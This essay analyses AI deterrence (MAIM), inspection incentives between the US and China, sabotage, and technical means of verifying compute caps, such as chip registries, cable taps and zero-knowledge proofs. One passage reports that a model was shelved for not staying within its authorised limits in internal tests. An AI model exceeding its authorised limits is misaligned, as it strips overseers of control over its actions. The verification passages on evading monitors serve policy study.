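Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival would lose 30 by attacking, through retaliation and lost trade, and 100 from a successful bid for dominance. If an attack is sure to work, the rival does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above 30 per cent.

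| Rival's suspicion before inspection | The state is making a bid | The state is not making a bid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Inspection brings on an attack | No attack either way |
| 40% | An attack comes either way | Inspection prevents an attack |

Here too, rivals can learn little from a refusal. While they suspect little, a state with a dangerous lead gains by refusing inspectors, but a harmless state also has nothing to gain by admitting them. Once they suspect a lot, the dangerous state no longer gains by refusing. A harmless state would then gain by admitting inspectors, but it might still refuse for fear of theft.

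Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes the same conflict in practical policy. Concealment and deception help protect a project from attack. Transparency may make rivals less hostile, but it also makes them better able to attack. A state therefore cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure rivals.

### Would rivals know when to strike?

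Most published criticism of MAIM concerns the assumption that a rival could recognise a bid for dominance in time. Arnold doubts this assumption because chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor measures of progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. The Modern War Institute at West Point likewise questions whether great powers would notice a rival nearing superintelligence.

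Arnold adds that a state might rationally spread false information that understates its progress, to avoid sabotage. Khrushchev did the opposite and exaggerated Soviet strength. Understating progress might backfire, because an American government that discovered the deception would have reason to think China was further ahead than it was.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, develops the objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a state could approach an intelligence recursion without openly starting one. It could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Abecassis would draw the forbidden line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where a rival could see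 a violation.

He also argues that the plan to use threats to obtain inspection is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspectors. But a state that needs inspectors to learn whether its rival has crossed the line cannot make a precise threat before they arrive. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail.

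Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their scheme. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response.

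The reply is less convincing about what a refusal means. If a state hardened its project and rejected demands for transparency after several warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But the Soviet Union refused inspectors partly to hide how weak it was, and Iraq obstructed them when it no longer had the banned weapons. A government that interpreted refusal this way might attack a state that was only hiding how far behind it was.

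### Would sabotage work?

Sabotage might achieve little even if a rival knew when to strike. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful if it slowed a rival down and forced it to spend money on protection.

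Other critics doubt that a rival would try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key people on both sides already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone will not.

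The lead may also be worth less than MAIM assumes. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys. A state that kept its nuclear weapons secure would therefore have less reason to attack a rival's data centres. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a huge one.

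Fearon's argument is persuasive about well-protected nuclear forces, but governments act on what they believe. Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. An open attack on a nuclear power still seems much less likely than theft or covert sabotage, so a state hiding an AI lead would probably worry most about those.

### Models that outsiders have not used

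Outsiders can badly misjudge a rival's AI progress even while watching it closely. According to Arnold, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers and many leading developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had not hidden a lead, and the world learned of R1 because the company released it.

American companies also have models that the public cannot use. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. A week earlier, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits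 in internal tests. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

A company made these decisions, so they do not show that the American government is concealing a lead. OpenAI also announced the mathematical results itself, which a company trying to hide its strength would be unlikely to do. Mueller observes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what their technology will do, because bold claims attract investment. This makes them more like Khrushchev, who exaggerated Soviet strength, than like a state hiding a lead.

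A rival state may not distinguish between a company's decision to withhold an AI model and a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers who think this way could mistake a model that OpenAI withholds for safety reasons for a secret weapon.

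### Whom American laboratories would let in

American AI companies have agreed to some outside checks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to admitting them and that Altman promised OpenAI would too. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. NDTV Profit's report describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

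The companies are therefore open to some outsiders. But an evaluator whom a company invites and can bind to confidentiality poses much less risk than an inspector who reports to Beijing. As reported, these promises don't give any foreign government access.

Trump's rejection of "globalist" regulation suggests he would refuse foreign inspectors, though he was speaking about regulation in general. The US government has also changed its mind before when inspection became a real prospect, as it did in 1987 over Soviet visits to American factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which supports a treaty, concedes that its plan would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information through verification. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

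Washington could try to reassure Beijing by promising never to use AI to threaten China's survival, but Patell and Guest explain that such a promise would be hard to believe. A penalty for breaking it that restrains the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger, and a later president might have different aims. Inspectors could not solve either problem, because they can report a country's capabilities but not what it will want in five years.

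Patell and Guest think rivals are easier to reassure when they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to gain one. If a leading state really were close to such an advantage, inspection could remove the second doubt and might make the state's promises less reassuring.

### Which side would lose more

A leader usually has more to lose when inspectors see how its models work, while a laggard has more to lose when they see where its chips came from. Suppose the laggard is seven months behind and each country inspects the other's largest project. The laggard learns enough to save three months, and the leader learns enough to save half a month. The gap shrinks to four and a half months, which hurts the leader. If the leader's inspectors also trace smuggled chips and the leader cuts off the supply, setting the laggard back four months, the gap grows to eight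 and a half months. The laggard is then worse off than before the inspections.

Whether a state would refuse inspection also depends on where its lead comes from. If it comes from a method that anyone with enough chips could copy, the leader should fear inspection more. If it comes from having five times as many chips, the leader could reveal its methods and its rival would still lack the chips to use them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the gap, so a government could favour inspection one year and oppose it the next.

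Sabotage tends to hurt the leader more, even if both sides do the same damage. A state that is losing the race may gladly give up its own project to destroy a better one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. An inspection that showed each side how to disable the other's data centres would therefore favour the laggard. The laggard would be in more danger only if its computing were concentrated in a few places while the leader's was spread across many, much as four launch pads were easier to destroy than 200.

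A leading state can reduce this danger by making its projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build this kind of resilience to deter conflict without slowing its own research. A country that could lose several data centres and carry on would risk less by letting inspectors see them. But Hendrycks and Khoja might see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

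A shared fear of superintelligence could still persuade the leading state to accept some losses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to superintelligence and concludes that controls could succeed even with an imperfect balance between transparency and security. The leading state would lose little by letting a rival see its project stop if it expected that project to end in disaster, but it would still have strong reason to hide its work if it expected to win safely.

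## AI checks that would reveal less

A state would accept inspection more readily if it revealed only whether the state was keeping an agreement. Engineers have proposed many such checks for AI, but most are still only designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by readiness. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs of training, were the least developed.

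### Satellites and power lines

SALT relied on satellites, which can pick out AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by their number of Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

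In the one test they rely on, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would also make it harder to find. Electricity records have the same weakness, because a small data centre uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. Using these records also depends on the local utility handing them over.

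A power meter at a known site could help show whether its chips do more work than the owner declares. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a meter alone limits hidden work only weakly, because the energy each operation needs depends on choices the operator makes. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work, but that check is more intrusive.

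### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because a training run could be split across several small data centres. Few companies would need watching. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A registry could number each new chip and track it from the factory to a data centre.

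Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Investigators may still not know which building a chip is in, even when they know who owns it.

A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari expects a software version of this check soon. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position.

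### Meters, taps and random racks

A meter inside each chip could count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and a cheating owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter, and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

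In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, rather than the chips. Their device computes a hash of everything that passes, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree.

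If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, they catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving by cable, and they expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The undeclared work could still run inside the building, which someone would have to guard against hidden cables and transmitters.

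Inspectors who visit in person can use the same arithmetic. If one rack in a hundred is not what the owner says it is, opening 300 racks at random gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such rack. The American zonal plan of 1962 relied on a similar idea. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now. Belfield describes a remote version in which auditors send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use.

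### Proofs that hide the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The developer then turns the calculation into equations and answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the numbers were false.

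Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving one fine-tuning step, a small adjustment to an existing model, took 122 to 249 seconds, even though the step used only one training example. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts this at about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one month of training would take the same machines about 83 years.

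Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the full training of a large model "prohibitively expensive". In their method, the developer instead proves how well the finished model does on test questions, which an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds. This method could support a limit on a model's capabilities but not a limit on training, because it does not show how much compute went into the model or whether the developer has another one.

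A neutral facility could check training with less computing by repeating only parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer records hashes of the model during training. A protected computer then loads the model from a chosen point, checks it against the hash, repeats that stretch of training, and passes it if the results match within a small tolerance. Inspectors would need to learn only whether it passed. But the model has to enter the facility, so a security failure there could give a rival the weights. Baker and colleagues' list of what engineers still have to build includes small computing centres that both sides can secure.

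| Check | What it can prove | What it still exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and utility records | A large site exists | Location, rough quantity | In use, weak below 10 megawatts |
| Power meter at a known site | A loose upper limit on work done | Quantity | Coarse checks only |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where registered chips went | Quantity, rough location | Near |
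| Meter inside the chip | How much work the chip did | Quantity | No secure prototype |
| Network tap | No undeclared results left by cable | Location, perhaps traffic volume | Design only |
| Random racks | Declared chips are as described | Location, hardware | Ready |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A declared calculation is correct | Model's general design, not its weights | Too slow for whole training runs |
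| Neutral facility | Recorded training is genuine | Little if secure, methods if not | Not yet built |

### Why a cap needs a count

Suppose a state wants to prove that it respects a cap on training without revealing how many chips it has. The cap is 10²⁴ operations, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other figures are invented. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run that reaches the cap takes about 694,000 chip-hours.

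The state declares 50,000 chips, which supply 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It lets a neutral facility re-run samples, which shows that at least 35.5 million of those hours went to permitted work. The remaining 500,000 hours are too few for a forbidden run. The unaccounted hours from two months would be enough, so the accounts have to be more exact if a run can last longer than a month.

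All this concerns only the declared chips. If the state has another 1,000 in an unmarked building, they can reach the cap in 29 days, and a site that small is hard to find by satellite. No proof about the declared 50,000 can rule out such a site. To do that, the rival has to know how many chips the state has ever made, bought or smuggled, subtract those it has scrapped or sold, and see whether 50,000 are left. If the figures match, the state has proved that it respects the cap, but it has also revealed its total capacity. The American delegation faced the same difficulty in 1957 over the proposed 15 per cent cut in Soviet arms.

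Random sampling does not solve this, because it detects false declarations as a share of the total, while the cap is an absolute amount. One per cent of 50,000 chips is 500, but one per cent of a million is 10,000, which is enough to reach the cap in three days. Inspectors therefore need the total to know how small a share they have to rule out.

The state could show its total number of chips to a neutral registry that told the rival only whether the figures matched. The rival would have to trust the registry, and the registry would have to watch the state's chip factories and find smuggled chips that appear in no records. Secrecy may matter little for legally imported chips anyway, since the sellers know how many they delivered.

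A higher cap eases the conflict. Some of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁷ operations. A thousand hidden chips would then need 79 years to reach it, and 100,000 would need more than nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 chips difficult to conceal, though not impossible, so a rival might be satisfied with a rough count. But the higher cap allows much more powerful models, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. To keep preventing the same abilities, the parties would have to lower the cap over time, and each reduction would require a more exact count.

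### Devices made by a rival

A monitoring device in a rival's data centre would be a good place to hide a spying tool. Chinese regulators have already voiced this suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip, and a supplier can hardly disprove it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of hardware checks, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could tamper with a chip's design, manufacture or packaging, and nobody could repair the chip afterwards. Ansari expects many governments to reject remote off-switches too.

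One reply is to design the device jointly and publish the plans. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist, and engineers from both countries could examine them. But a published plan does not prove that the chip in the device matches it. Baker and colleagues list the task of checking a scan of a finished chip against its design as an unsolved problem. Ansari reports a proposal to require the consent of several governments for remote shutdown, though nobody has worked out the details.

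Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only the expected hashes leave the building. The two sides generate the device's random numbers together, because either side could use them to hide messages if it chose them alone. This design addresses the fear of spying better than an open design does, because the operator can check the device's output without knowing what is inside the device. However, it does not prevent the people who guard the building from looking around.

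Broad secrecy rules are harder to address through technical design. Before a hash could leave a Chinese data centre, an official might have to certify that it contained no state secret or "work secret". Like a Soviet clerk choosing a secrecy grade for a report, the official would be safer erring on the side of secrecy, however good the cryptography was. China's leaders could exempt the hashes from the rules, which would be easier than opening whole buildings to inspectors.

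Baker and colleagues also propose methods that need little new technology, including interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. These could uncover hidden chips that no device monitors. They would probably work worst in the most secretive states, where an engineer might go to prison for speaking to a foreign inspector.
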